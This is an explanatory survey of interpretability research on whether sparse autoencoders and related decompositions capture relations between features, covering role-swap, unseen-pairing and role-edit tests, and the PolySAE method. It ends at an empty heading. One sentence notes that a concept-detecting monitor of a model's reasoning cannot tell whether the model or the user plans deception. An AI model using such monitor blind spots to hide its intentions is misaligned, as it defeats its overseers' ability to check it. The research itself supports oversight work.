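# Decomposing neural networks into feature interactions, and whether this recovers relations

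## Features, sparse dictionaries and what a list of active features leaves out

Mechanistic interpretability researchers record the numbers a trained neural network computes between its input and output, called activations, and try to work out what they represent and how they produce the network's behaviour. With language models, they usually start by describing an internal state as a list of active features. A feature is a direction in the network's activation space that represents one property of the input, such as legal vocabulary or the mention of a doctor.

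A list of active features would include "doctor", "nurse" and "treated" whether the doctor treated the nurse or the nurse treated the doctor, so those three features don't show who treated whom. A number of newer methods therefore also try to describe how features act on one another. Some of these methods may recover relations, meaning who did what to whom, while others may only record that certain features appear or act together. Telling these cases apart takes some care.

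### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one running vector for each token position. That vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a single layer as two additions to it:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

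h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream before the layer, Attn is the attention module and MLP is the multilayer perceptron. The equations omit layer normalisation, a rescaling step. At any depth, the residual stream equals the token's initial vector plus everything earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only route through which layers exchange information.

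The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every coordinate of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The nonlinear function allows two features to produce an effect together that neither produces alone, instead of only adding their separate effects.

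Attention moves information between positions. An attention module consists of several heads, and each head does two things. First it computes a query-key (QK) score for a pair of positions i and j, from their vectors xᵢ and xⱼ and two learned matrices Q and K:

score(i, j) = (Qxᵢ) · (Kxⱼ)

After a rescaling, the softmax function turns the scores for position i into positive weights aᵢⱼ that sum to one. The head then multiplies each xⱼ by two further matrices, V and O, and adds the weighted sum of the products OVxⱼ to the residual stream at position i. This is the output-value (OV) path. In models that generate text from left to right, j covers only position i and earlier ones, as in the formulas of *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). Elhage and colleagues chiefly emphasize that the two steps are separate. The QK score determines which positions a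 head reads from, the OV path determines what it copies, and one can study either without the other.

### How a sparse autoencoder produces the list

A single coordinate of a network's activation vectors often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the network represents many more features than the vectors have dimensions, by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions. The interference stays tolerable because few features are active on any one input.

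A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to undo this packing. Its encoder multiplies an activation vector x by a matrix E, adds a bias b and sets negative results to zero:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

The result z is the sparse code. It has one entry for every item in a large dictionary, and on a given input most of the entries are zero. Researchers call each dictionary item a latent. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the latents' directions d₁, d₂ and so on, plus a constant vector c:

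x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises large codes, which drives most entries to zero, and the constant λ sets the balance between the two. Designers usually fix the length of every dᵢ at one. Otherwise training could shrink the code and lengthen the directions to match, which would lower the penalty without making the code sparser.

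Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained early SAEs on two small open models whose residual streams have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. One latent was active almost only on apostrophes, and removing it lowered the model's score for a following "s". They also had a language model describe each latent and then predict from the description where else the latent would be active. By this measure, latents were on average easier to interpret than single neurons or random directions, though the advantage shrank towards the last layer. Among the first five latents in one dictionary, the description that led to the worst predictions was the one that mentions grammatical roles, "actions performed by a subject or object". Those predictions had a correlation of −0.11 with the latent's real activity, although a single case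 proves little.

Later dictionaries have millions of latents. The decoder has mostly stayed the same, a plain weighted sum.

### One sum for two sentences

If a sentence's representation is the sum of its word vectors, with (1, 0) for "cats" and (0, 1) for "dogs", then the nouns add up to (1, 1) in both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". The verb adds the same vector to each, so the two sentences have the same representation. An SAE must therefore return the same code for both, however large its dictionary.

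The sentences come from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* by McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026). They point out that the same problem arises in arithmetic, where 4 − 7 differs from 7 − 4, and in logic, where "if P, then Q" differs from "if Q, then P". Cognitive scientists have long called this the binding problem.

A transformer keeps one vector per token, which eases the problem but doesn't settle how a vector that summarises several words stores their arrangement. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) analyses one such vector, the one at a sentence's closing full stop, because earlier studies found that it captures the sentence's content.

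A dictionary could keep the plain sum and still separate the two sentences by holding "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two unrelated entries. Each would be a conjunctive feature, one feature for one fixed pairing of a word with a role. McCoy and colleagues doubt that language models work like this, since a model would need an independent representation for every combination of word and position. How many more representations it would need depends on the number of roles. Zhang and McCoy draw the subjects and objects of their test sentences from 77 occupations, so the nouns would need 154 conjunctive features, compared with 79 separate vectors for the occupations and the two roles. That increase is manageable, but it becomes a problem when clauses sit inside clauses and every word can appear in dozens of positions. Even with only two roles, nothing in such a dictionary connects "cats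 as subject" with "cats as object", so a reader has to discover that both entries concern cats.

In real models, the SAE code for a phrase is not simply the union of the codes for its words. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) recorded which latents were active on a noun in a sentence such as "This is a shovel", then put adjectives before the noun and recorded again. Typically, between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents stopped being active, whereas a union would have kept all the latents for "shovel" and added some for "yellow". Sufficiently wide SAEs did behave like unions on artificial vectors that were sums of known features, so sparse codes can work this way. In a real model, the codes for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" will therefore probably differ somewhere, but codes differ for many reasons, and a difference alone is not enough to determine who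 is chasing whom.

### Co-occurrence, interaction, ordered interaction and binding

Researchers describe quite different findings as relations between features, and four words help to keep them apart.

Co-occurrence means that two features are active on the same input. In an article about a film star who stops for coffee, a "star" latent and a "coffee" latent will both be active. This follows from the text and from what the latents detect, and the network may never use the two together.

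Two features interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou et al., 2026) gives the example of "Starbucks", where "star" and "coffee" together produce a meaning that neither has alone. Suppose that "star" alone raises the model's score for the next word "latte" by 1, "coffee" alone raises it by 2, and both together raise it by 7. The interaction is the extra 4. An additive decoder has no term for this, so Starbucks must either have its own latent or be represented by "star" and "coffee", with the same "star" latent that is used for a film star.

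A surplus of this kind has no direction, since "star with coffee" and "coffee with star" are the same pair. In an ordered interaction, feature i acting on feature j differs from j acting on i. The QK score is an example, because it treats the two positions differently. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) distinguishes two effects an active feature can have on a head. It can change what its own position attends to, through the query, or how much attention that position receives from later ones, through the key. With the same vectors for cats and dogs as before, if QᵀK has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), a query from "cats" to a key at "dogs" scores 1, while a query from "dogs" to a key at "cats" scores 0.

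Binding is the representation of which filler holds which role, such as which animal is the agent (the one who acts) and which is the patient (the one acted upon). *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentences "the tiger punched the panther" and "the panther was punched by the tiger", which have the same binding even though the nouns change places. In "the panther punched the tiger", the nouns also change places, but the binding is reversed. An ordered interaction that tracked only which noun came first would therefore be right about active sentences and wrong about passive ones. A network may well use order to help work out a binding, but showing that an interaction depends on order does not yet show that it represents binding.

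### How a network might combine features

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, proposed a research programme on this gap. They collected ways a network could combine feature vectors into relations, some of them decades old, and considered how dictionary learning would represent each. They expected two kinds of failure. A dictionary might contain several vectors for one concept, or it might miss the relational information altogether. They call their arguments conjectural, and much of the reasoning concerns idealised random vectors.

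The simplest mechanism on their list is additive matrix binding. To store the ordered pair (x, y), the network applies a different matrix to each member and adds the results:

r = Ax + By

For example, in four dimensions, let cats be (1, 0, 0, 0) and dogs be (0, 1, 0, 0). Let A leave a vector unchanged and let B swap its first two coordinates with its last two. Then "cats chase dogs" is (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0, 1), and "dogs chase cats" is (0, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0). We can check whether cats are the object by taking the inner product of the sentence's vector with B applied to cats, which is (0, 0, 1, 0). The result is 0 for the first sentence and 1 for the second. The scheme can encode a whole tree if the same rule combines the vectors of the two children at every node.

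Attention does something close to this whenever the OV path adds a transformed copy of one position's vector to another position. However, Wattenberg and Viégas caution that real heads have low-rank matrices and sit among nonlinear steps, and that different heads are not guaranteed to write in nearly perpendicular directions.

An SAE trained on such vectors will find four directions, one for each coordinate, and two of them will represent cats. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features. In general, m underlying features turn into 2m latents when the network stores pairs, and into 3m when it stores lists of three. An echo feature looks exactly like a conjunctive feature. The network in the example applies one general rule, the matrix B, to every object in every sentence, but the dictionary lists the results as unrelated entries. So a latent for "doctor as agent" does not show whether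 the network stores the pairing as one unit or builds it by a rule.

Echoes could also mislead attempts to change a model's behaviour. Suppose a layer adds to each token's vector a transformed copy of the previous token's vector, and that v is the direction for toxic text. After the layer, toxicity can appear as v, from the current token, or as Av, from the previous one. A classifier trained on the vector of a harmless final token may learn to rely on Av alone and predict well. But subtracting Av may not make the model less toxic if its next word depends mainly on v. Wattenberg and Viégas call this a predict/control discrepancy. They note that several groups had already reported different best directions for detecting a behaviour and for steering it. This fits their account, though a classifier can pick up a non-causal correlation for many other reasons.

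A second family of mechanisms multiplies vectors. The outer product xyᵀ is a table of every coordinate of x times every coordinate of y. For cats and dogs in two dimensions, the pair (cats, dogs) gives a table with a single 1 in the top right corner, and (dogs, cats) gives one with a single 1 in the bottom left. The table has n² entries, but the residual stream has room for only n, so a network would have to compress it. In dictionary learning, m features yield m² possible pairs, each with its own direction, so a thousand features yield a million pairs. Many will be too rare for an SAE to find. In Wattenberg and Viégas's example, "inspiring" and "architecture" may each be common enough to get a latent even if "inspiring architecture" is not. They call what the dictionary misses in this way dark matter. As a possible trace of multiplication, they point to an early SAE dictionary that had no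 general latent for English prepositions but had separate latents for prepositions in scientific text and in discussions of poetry.

They thought the evidence that real networks multiply this way was mixed, with largely negative results for the image-and-text model CLIP and some encouraging ones for recurrent networks. McCoy and colleagues have since used a version of the same idea, approximating the internal states of seven large language models with tensor products of roles and fillers.

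The remaining mechanisms spread a relation over several tokens. A token's vector might contain a pointer, which is a transformed copy of another token's positional code. Or two tokens might have matching identifiers, meaning that for some matrix M, the vectors Mtᵢ and Mtⱼ are nearly equal when tokens i and j belong together. Identifiers are the hardest case for dictionary learning because all that matters is whether two of them match. As far as Wattenberg and Viégas could tell, the identifiers' values might be effectively random from one text to the next. An SAE would then have no recurring direction to find, and an identifier's value would not correspond to any property of the input.

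Later work is more encouraging on this last point. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports that activations jointly encode an entity index and a relation index in a low-dimensional linear subspace. Identifiers this regular are not random. However, the search relied on labels for the indices, and SAEs train without labels, so ordinary dictionary learning might still miss this subspace.

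Wattenberg and Viégas ended by proposing experiments. Researchers could build synthetic vectors with a known binding rule and see what an SAE returns. They could train dictionaries on the differences between token vectors, since differences seem to encode grammatical relations in some models. They could also look for a single matrix that maps many latents onto their apparent duplicates. Finding one would be strong evidence of echoes and would help organize a large dictionary.

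### Inside one vector and between positions

These mechanisms leave two places to look for interactions. One is within a single vector, where features from several words are already present and an MLP can combine them nonlinearly. The other is between positions, where a QK score compares two separate vectors.

There is some evidence that information about who did what to whom is easier to find in a language model's attention heads than in its summary vectors for sentences. Denning and colleagues took 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" and made versions that kept the roles but changed the syntax, and others that kept the syntax but swapped the roles. They then compared the summary vectors that four language models formed for each sentence. Sentences with the same construction and opposite roles had more similar vectors than sentences with the same meaning in different constructions,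 while people judged the reverse. The team found little sign of role information in any subset of the vectors' coordinates, but some attention heads captured the roles reliably whatever the syntax.

The models were BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 and Persimmon, which are all now old and have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Results from newer models look different. Zhang and McCoy trained linear classifiers on the full-stop vectors of Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, and recovered subject, verb and object with high accuracy. But all their sentences follow one active template, "the … will … the …", so a classifier that had learned only which noun comes first would do as well as one that had learned who acts. The two results are compatible if summary vectors store word order more plainly than agent and patient.

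Analyzing only one of the two places can miss what happens in the other. For example, an attention head may use its QK score to match a verb with its agent, then copy a single property of the agent through the OV path. The vector at the destination then contains that property, but neither position's list of features includes the comparison that selected it.

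## Tests that tell binding from co-occurrence

Suppose a decomposition returns different sets of features for "the doctor treated the nurse" and "the nurse treated the doctor". It may have captured who treated whom, or only which noun came first, or it may have a separate memorised entry for each noun in each position. Three tests help tell these cases apart.

### Swapping roles, withholding pairs and editing roles

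The role-swap test compares two inputs that have the same words but exchanged roles, such as "the doctor treated the nurse" and "the nurse treated the doctor." If a decomposition gives both the same code, it has lost the binding. If the codes differ, the difference should depend on the roles, so whatever separates these two sentences should also separate "the nurse was treated by the doctor" from "the doctor was treated by the nurse."

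In the unseen-pairing test, researchers fit the decomposition on examples that leave out certain role-filler pairs, then test it on examples that contain them. "Lawyer" might appear only as a patient during fitting, then as an agent during testing. The researchers withhold these pairs only from the decomposition. The network was already trained on text of every kind, so the test concerns how its existing vectors are organised, not whether the network can generalise.

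A score on this test means little without a chance level, which McCoy and colleagues derive by counting arrangements. Suppose the test sentence is "the doctor treated the nurse, and the lawyer advised the teacher", and the examples used to fit the decomposition never had "doctor", "lawyer" or "teacher" in the slots they fill here. At best, the decomposition can place "nurse" correctly and identify the other three nouns. If the network has no general way of combining nouns with roles, nothing learned from other pairs helps to match those nouns to the three open slots. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible arrangements and only one is right, so the chance level is 1/6. For n withheld pairs it is 1/n!.

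This baseline is strict because it treats the leftover fillers as already known. Guessing three fillers from a vocabulary of 26 letters would get all three right only once in 17,576 tries. An example with one withheld pair can't test binding, because the one leftover noun has to go in the one open slot, so the chance level is 1. With two withheld pairs it is still 1/2, and a simple sentence has only two nouns. Longer structures therefore make a better test, and McCoy and colleagues used lists of five words and sentences with two clauses. They also ran the test on networks whose internal structure they knew, and their decomposition handled unseen pairs only when the network combined roles and fillers systematically. On trained networks, the decomposition beat the baseline in nearly every case.

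Both of these tests examine representations, and a network could represent roles without using that information. The role-edit test therefore changes the role component of a representation and lets the network finish its computation. For "the doctor treated the nurse", researchers would subtract the contributions of "doctor as agent" and "nurse as patient" and add those of "doctor as patient" and "nurse as agent". If the network relies on this component, its answer to "Who gave the treatment?" should change from the doctor to the nurse, and its answers to unrelated questions should stay the same. McCoy and colleagues had considerable success with role edits of this kind in GPT-OSS-20B.

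### "The doctor treated the nurse" in three codes

A bag of features represents "the doctor treated the nurse" and "the nurse treated the doctor" identically, as {doctor, treated, nurse}, so it fails the role-swap test. It also fails the other tests, because it doesn't assign nouns to roles in either familiar or unfamiliar pairings, and it has no role component to edit.

Conjunctive features give {doctor as agent, treated as verb, nurse as patient}. After the swap the set is {nurse as agent, treated as verb, doctor as patient}, so this code passes the role-swap test. But if "lawyer as agent" was missing from the fitting examples, the dictionary has no entry for it, and the entry for "lawyer as patient" doesn't help construct one. The code can therefore score no higher than 1/n! on withheld pairs. In the role-edit test, replacing "doctor as agent" with "doctor as patient" may well change the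 network's answer, but this kind of edit works only for pairs that have entries.

In a true role-filler code, each pair is the product of a vector for the filler and a vector for the role. Zhang and McCoy write the whole as h = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …, where ⊗ is the outer product. Let "doctor" be (1, 0), "nurse" (0, 1), the agent role (1, 0) and the patient role (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, "the doctor treated the nurse" is a two-by-two table with ones in the top left and bottom right corners. The reversed sentence has its ones in the other two corners. Suppose the data used for the fit include "lawyer" only as a patient, where it fills the second column with (1, 1). This shows that the vector for "lawyer" is (1, 1). The agent vector comes from sentences about other people, and the product of the two puts (1, 1) in the first column, which is the correct code for a pair that was not in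 the data. Role edits also work because the contribution of any noun in any role can be calculated this way.

| Code | Role swap | Unseen pairing | Role edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of features | fails | fails | fails |
| Conjunctive features | passes | no better than 1/n! | can pass for pairs that have entries |
| Role-filler code | passes | passes | passes if the network uses the code |

Additive matrix binding, which applies one matrix to whatever fills a role, would behave like the role-filler code in the table. But McCoy and colleagues point out that a product of role and filler vectors can reach a degenerate solution that stores every pair as its own unit. A decomposition with the right form can therefore still fail, so it still needs the unseen-pairing test.

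### Controls

A code that tracks only which noun comes first would pass all three tests on active sentences. The remedy is to cross role with word order, which takes four sentences:

- The doctor treated the lawyer. (agent, first)
- The lawyer was treated by the doctor. (agent, second)
- The doctor was treated by the lawyer. (patient, first)
- The lawyer treated the doctor. (patient, second)

Averaging the two sentences in which the doctor is the agent, and separately the two in which the doctor is the patient, cancels the effect of position. A classifier might still learn a narrow rule, such as choosing a noun based on whether the sentence contains "by". Adding other constructions, such as clefts ("it was the doctor who treated the lawyer") and relative clauses, makes that harder.

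The choice of events also matters, because common sense is enough to identify the kicker in "the ball was kicked by the boy". Denning and colleagues used events in which either person could plausibly have been the actor. They also kept the same nouns and verb in the passive and role-swapped versions, so that neither version had an advantage from shared vocabulary.

A code with 16 active directions holds less information than a residual stream with 5,120 dimensions, so a classifier may read roles less accurately from the code only because the code is smaller. To control for size, researchers can also compare the code with a rank-matched random subspace, meaning a randomly chosen subspace with the same number of dimensions. If the classifier does no better with the code than with the random subspace, the code's particular directions are not especially informative about roles.

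Edits need their own controls, because a large enough push in any direction may change a model's answer. One control is to push along the direction fitted for an entity absent from the sentence, such as a chef. The chef has no role to change, so any effect must come from something other than binding. Other controls are random directions of equal length and directions fitted after shuffling the agent and patient labels.

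The token at which researchers read the activations also limits what they can find. In a model that processes text from left to right, the vector at "doctor" depends only on the text up to that word. It is therefore identical in "the doctor treated the lawyer" and "the doctor was treated by the lawyer", so no method can tell from that vector whether the doctor gave or received treatment.

### Roles in a vocabulary-indexed code

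In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) applied most of these controls to a sparse code with ready-made labels. The code comes from the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2026. The lens gives each vocabulary token the direction in the residual stream that, on average, raises the model's score for producing that token. Dawlah and colleagues approximated each activation vector as a positively weighted sum of at most 16 of these directions. Gurnee and colleagues had left open whether concepts in this part of the stream are bound to roles.

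The answer matters because the lens has been proposed as a way to monitor a model's unspoken reasoning. A monitor that detects only which concepts are active cannot distinguish "the model plans to deceive the user" from "the user plans to deceive the model".

The team tested Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT on 600 families of four sentences each, crossing role with position as above. The families covered three pairs of people (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger) and four constructions (active or passive, cleft, relative clause and dative). To measure which role a model assigned to each noun, they added a question such as who had treated someone, began the answer with "The", and compared the probabilities of the two nouns as the next word. In a worked example with a doctor and a lawyer, the sign of the log-odds for "doctor" depended on the doctor's role,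 and position changed only the size. The log-odds were 8.75 and 8.37 in the two sentences where the doctor was the agent, and −1.00 and −2.38 in the two where the doctor was the patient.

**Decoding.** Dawlah and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read the target person's role from the vector at the end of the sentence, where chance accuracy is 0.5. Across the three models, accuracy was 0.975 to 0.989 from the full residual stream but 0.573 to 0.587 from the 16-direction code. The code did slightly worse than a random subspace of the same rank, which gave 0.589 to 0.643. Subtracting the code from the stream left accuracy at 0.949 to 0.984, so nearly all the role information lies outside the code. A classifier that multiplies pairs of coordinates, which could in principle detect a product of role and filler, did not read the role reliably from the code either.

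The high figures for the residual stream are less informative about binding than they look. The classifiers were tested on the same pairs of people they were trained on, so a network with a separate feature for "doctor as agent" would give the same result. When the team trained on two pairs and tested on the third, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 0.283 for the full stream. They attribute this below-chance result to the probing set-up, because it affected every source of activations. At the person's own token, the full stream transferred to new pairs with an accuracy of 0.594 to 0.644, while the 16-direction code stayed near chance at 0.510 to 0.524. Even a perfect classifier would average only 0.75 here, because in the active and passive sentences half the tokens come before any evidence of the role. Still, the transfer result is the closest the study comes to testing unseen pairings,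 and it gives only modest support for a general role direction.

**Steering.** For the edits, the team fitted a direction r for each person and added it to the residual stream, once towards "agent" and once towards "patient". They measured the effect with a binding score. Let L be the log-odds of the target noun, averaged over the two word orders. The natural gap G is L in the agent sentences minus L in the patient sentences, which is 8.56 − (−1.69) = 10.25 in the worked example. Each push changes this gap by some amount ΔG, and the score is

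BS = −(ΔG towards agent + ΔG towards patient) / 2

Suppose a push towards "agent" raises the log-odds by 3 in sentences where the person is the patient, but by only 1 where the person is already the agent, so the gap shrinks by 2. If the opposite push also shrinks it by 2, the score is 2. A push that raises the log-odds by 3 in every sentence leaves the gap unchanged and scores 0, because it has only made the model more likely to name that person.

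The fitted directions changed the answers, except in Qwen3.6-27B. In Gemma-3-12B, pushing towards "agent" moved the log-odds by 0.94, pushing towards "patient" moved them by −0.99, and a random direction had almost no effect. But in all three models, the binding scores were indistinguishable from those of the controls. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, for example, the score at the strongest push was −0.18, compared with −0.22 for the direction of a person who was not in the sentence.

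Dawlah and colleagues give one reason to be careful with this negative result. To check that their edits were strong enough, they swapped the lens components of two nouns, turning "doctor" into "nurse". This should have raised the probability of the other noun by at least 0.05, but the increases across all three models were only between 0.0001 and 0.0048. The role directions may have nothing to do with binding, or the edits may have been too weak to affect it. The failed check doesn't affect the decoding results, which involve no editing. For future work, they suggest a better check, which is to copy in the activation from the sentence with the opposite roles and measure how far that moves the answer.

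The other reason is that the score can be zero even when the model has a real role direction. If that direction contributed additively to the log-odds, pushing along it would shift agent and patient sentences equally. A positive score would be good evidence of binding, but a score near zero does not rule it out.

Dawlah and colleagues ablated the ten most active lens directions and measured what share of the model's margin on the role question disappeared. To exclude general damage, they subtracted the share lost on a recall question, which asked which person matched a professional cue. When they ablated at the person's token in Gemma-3-27B-IT, the extra loss on roles was 0.275 of the margin, compared with 0.006 for a random subspace of equal rank. Accuracy on the role question fell from 0.990 to 0.740. Two other versions of the lens gave similar results. Ablating at the end of the sentence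 did no damage.

By the study's criteria, Gemma-3-27B-IT was the only model of the three in which ablation damaged binding. Qwen3.6-27B showed almost no effect. Gemma-3-12B had a similar loss of 0.273 at the person's token, but ablating a random subspace also caused a loss of 0.101, and the recall question was not well enough matched in difficulty for the comparison to count. Ablation may therefore have damaged binding in Gemma-3-12B too. Gemma-3-27B-IT is also the only instruction-tuned model of the three and more than twice the size of the other Gemma model, so the study cannot show which of these differences matters. The ablation shows that Gemma-3-27B-IT's answers to questions about roles depend on the removed directions. It doesn't show that those directions store the roles, and the decoding results suggest that they mostly do not.

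### Latents for a name in one role

A dictionary learned from data can look much more sensitive to roles. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The prompts used 16 names in both orders, and the activations came from the last token at layer 9. For every name, at least one latent had a mean activation of 30 to 52 when the name was the indirect object and 0 to 7 when it was the subject.

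That result clearly passes the role-swap test, with word order controlled. These latents also look like textbook conjunctive features, one for Mary as recipient and another for Tom as recipient. However, the indirect object is always the word the model is about to produce. At the last token, a latent for "Mary is the recipient" would be active on the same prompts as a latent for "the next word is Mary", so the experiment can't show whether these latents represent a role or a prediction. Having the model continue with the giver's name instead would help distinguish the two.

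Munigety's results for new names resemble what conjunctive features would produce. None of the ten most selective latents was the strongest for any of eight common names missing from the SAE's training prompts. Instead, one latent was strongest for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate, another for Lucy and Emma, and a third for Peter and Paul. These shared latents might encode something general about a name in that position, but knowing which latent is strongest isn't enough to tell Anna from Mark. This is not quite the unseen-pairing test, because the names themselves were new to the SAE. A strict version would include Mary as a subject in training and leave her out only as a recipient.

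Removing one of the selective latents lowered the model's preference for the right name by about 0.7 logits on that name's prompts and had almost no effect on the others. Yet the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly with 15 such latents removed together. The most selective latents did not have the largest effects. The one for Sid was 321 times as active in one role as in the other, but removing it had a third of the effect of removing the one for Jane, whose ratio was about 19. When Munigety reworded the prompts with a cleft, the latents remained active, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. A latent can therefore track a role reliably while the model depends on it only a little. Munigety removed latents but did not edit roles, which would have meant switching off the latent for Mary, switching on the one for John, and checking whether the model then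 named John.

### Roles of variables in programs

Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, ran a related comparison on computer programs, with a much larger set of paired examples. They treat a variable's role as a pattern of behaviour. A "stepper" moves through predictable values, a "gatherer" accumulates contributions, and a "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value found so far. As in the role-swap test, the names can stay fixed while the role changes. For example, replacing "total += result" with "total = result" turns "total" from a gatherer into a variable that holds only the latest value. But a variable can change its role without another variable taking over the old one, so this is not binding in the sense of agent and patient.

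The team collected 1,698 such pairs, with language models reviewing each edit, and checked how often a classifier for the original role scored the original program higher than the edited one. Chance is 50%. Across five models, classifiers on the residual stream were right in 81% to 88% of pairs, classifiers on the SAE's reconstruction of the same activations in 74% to 78%, and single latents in 62% to 71%. A simple text classifier, which saw only the characters of the program up to the point of measurement, was right in 75%, so the reconstructions were at best slightly better than surface text. SAEs seem to lose some of the information that distinguishes one role from another, and any method that starts from SAE latents would lack that information too.

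Even the residual-stream classifiers did less well when they had to classify each program on its own instead of comparing the two in a pair. They usually scored the edited version lower than the original, but with thresholds fixed in advance, they still assigned the original role to 68% to 71% of the edited programs. Renaming the variables to neutral identifiers made little difference, so the classifiers were not just relying on names such as "total". Accuracy depended much more on which token was measured. In one layer of each model, accuracy on the pairs was between 50% and 59% at the variable's own token, which often comes before the expression that determines its role, and between 86% and 92% at a copy of the variable's name inserted after the statement.

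Vasson and colleagues also tried something close to a role edit, adding or removing the directions of role-related latents while smaller Gemma models were writing programs. Removing a direction often eliminated the role from the program but usually broke the program too. In Gemma 3 12B, for example, the role disappeared in 131 of 187 cases, and the new program passed its tests in only 15 of those. Changes that left a working program were 1 to 4 percentage points more common than with random latents, but the uncertainty intervals all included zero.

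## Dictionaries whose decoder multiplies features

Koromilas and colleagues propose PolySAE for cases like "Starbucks". It adds products of two or three latents as extra terms in an SAE's decoder. These terms can represent a meaning that arises only when features occur together. On their own, they can't represent who did what to whom, because the order of the factors doesn't change their product.

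### The decoder step by step

PolySAE uses a standard encoder. In the basic version, the encoder computes ReLU(Ex + b), keeps the 64 largest of the 16,384 entries, and sets the rest to zero to give the sparse code z. Koromilas and colleagues kept the encoder linear, apart from this selection, so that each latent would still correspond to one direction in activation space.

The most direct way to add products would be to learn a separate output vector for every pair of latents. For GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, that would take about 103 billion numbers. PolySAE compresses the code first. It gives each latent i a list of numbers uᵢ and adds these lists up in proportion to the activations:

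p = z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + …

In GPT-2 Small, p has 768 entries. If q stands for the first 64 of them, the reconstruction is

x̂ = c + C₁p + λ₂C₂(q ∗ q) + λ₃C₃(q ∗ q ∗ q)

Here ∗ multiplies lists entry by entry, and the matrices C₁, C₂ and C₃ turn the results into vectors of the same size as x. Training also sets the constants λ₂ and λ₃. If both are zero, PolySAE is an ordinary SAE.

The interaction comes from squaring the entries of q. Suppose "star" contributes 0.6 to one entry and "coffee" contributes 0.8. Squaring gives 0.36 for "star" alone and 0.64 for "coffee" alone, which add up to 1. When both are active, the entry is 1.4 and its square is 1.96. The extra 0.96, which equals 2 × 0.6 × 0.8, is the interaction. Over all 64 entries, the pair adds a vector proportional to C₂(u_star ∗ u_coffee), which can point in a different direction from either latent's own vector.

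The higher-order terms use only 64 of the 768 entries because Koromilas and colleagues wanted the simpler terms to account for most of the reconstruction, a principle they take from polynomial approximation theory. The restriction also makes about 134 million possible pairs share 64 patterns of interaction, so the decoder can't store an arbitrary vector for each pair. In GPT-2 Small, ranks above 64 did not improve reconstruction. The whole extension adds about 3% to the SAE's parameters.

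### Reconstruction and probing

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs on four language models, using three ways of enforcing sparsity. They measured reconstruction error and how well a classifier could sort texts using only the latent whose average activation differed most between the classes. The six classification tasks included identifying the language of a text, a person's profession from a biography, and the sentiment of a product review. They scored the classifier by F1, which combines precision and recall.

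The table gives results for the basic version, with the ordinary SAE's figure first in each cell. The five-latent scores come from adding the reported average gains to the one-latent scores.

| Model | Mean squared error | F1, one latent | F1, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.52 / 0.55 | 67.1 / 77.9 | 82.3 / 84.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.03 / 0.04 | 71.2 / 77.0 | 81.4 / 86.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.23 / 0.23 | 75.9 / 81.9 | 86.1 / 88.5 |
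| Gemma-2-2B | 1.59 / 1.65 | 67.7 / 68.4 | 84.6 / 77.6 |

Across all twelve combinations of model and sparsity method, PolySAE's one-latent scores averaged about 8 points higher than the ordinary SAE's. The gain was smallest on Gemma-2-2B, the largest model. With five latents, PolySAE's advantage on GPT-2 Small fell from 10.8 points to 2.4, and the ordinary SAE scored higher on Gemma-2-2B. PolySAE seems to concentrate information that an ordinary SAE spreads over several latents, at least in the smaller models.

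These classifiers read the code z, which contains no products, so the product terms can only have helped indirectly, by changing what the encoder learned. Koromilas and colleagues suggest that the products absorb variation due to context, which leaves each latent with a more focused meaning. That is plausible, but none of the six tasks requires knowing who did what to whom.

PolySAE's reconstruction error was higher than the ordinary SAE's in seven of the twelve combinations, equal in two and lower in three. The differences were small and had little effect on the language models' predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activation. But PolySAE includes the ordinary decoder as a special case, so if products of features made up a large part of the residual stream, PolySAE should reconstruct it noticeably better, unless training failed to find those products.

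### Interaction weights and co-occurrence

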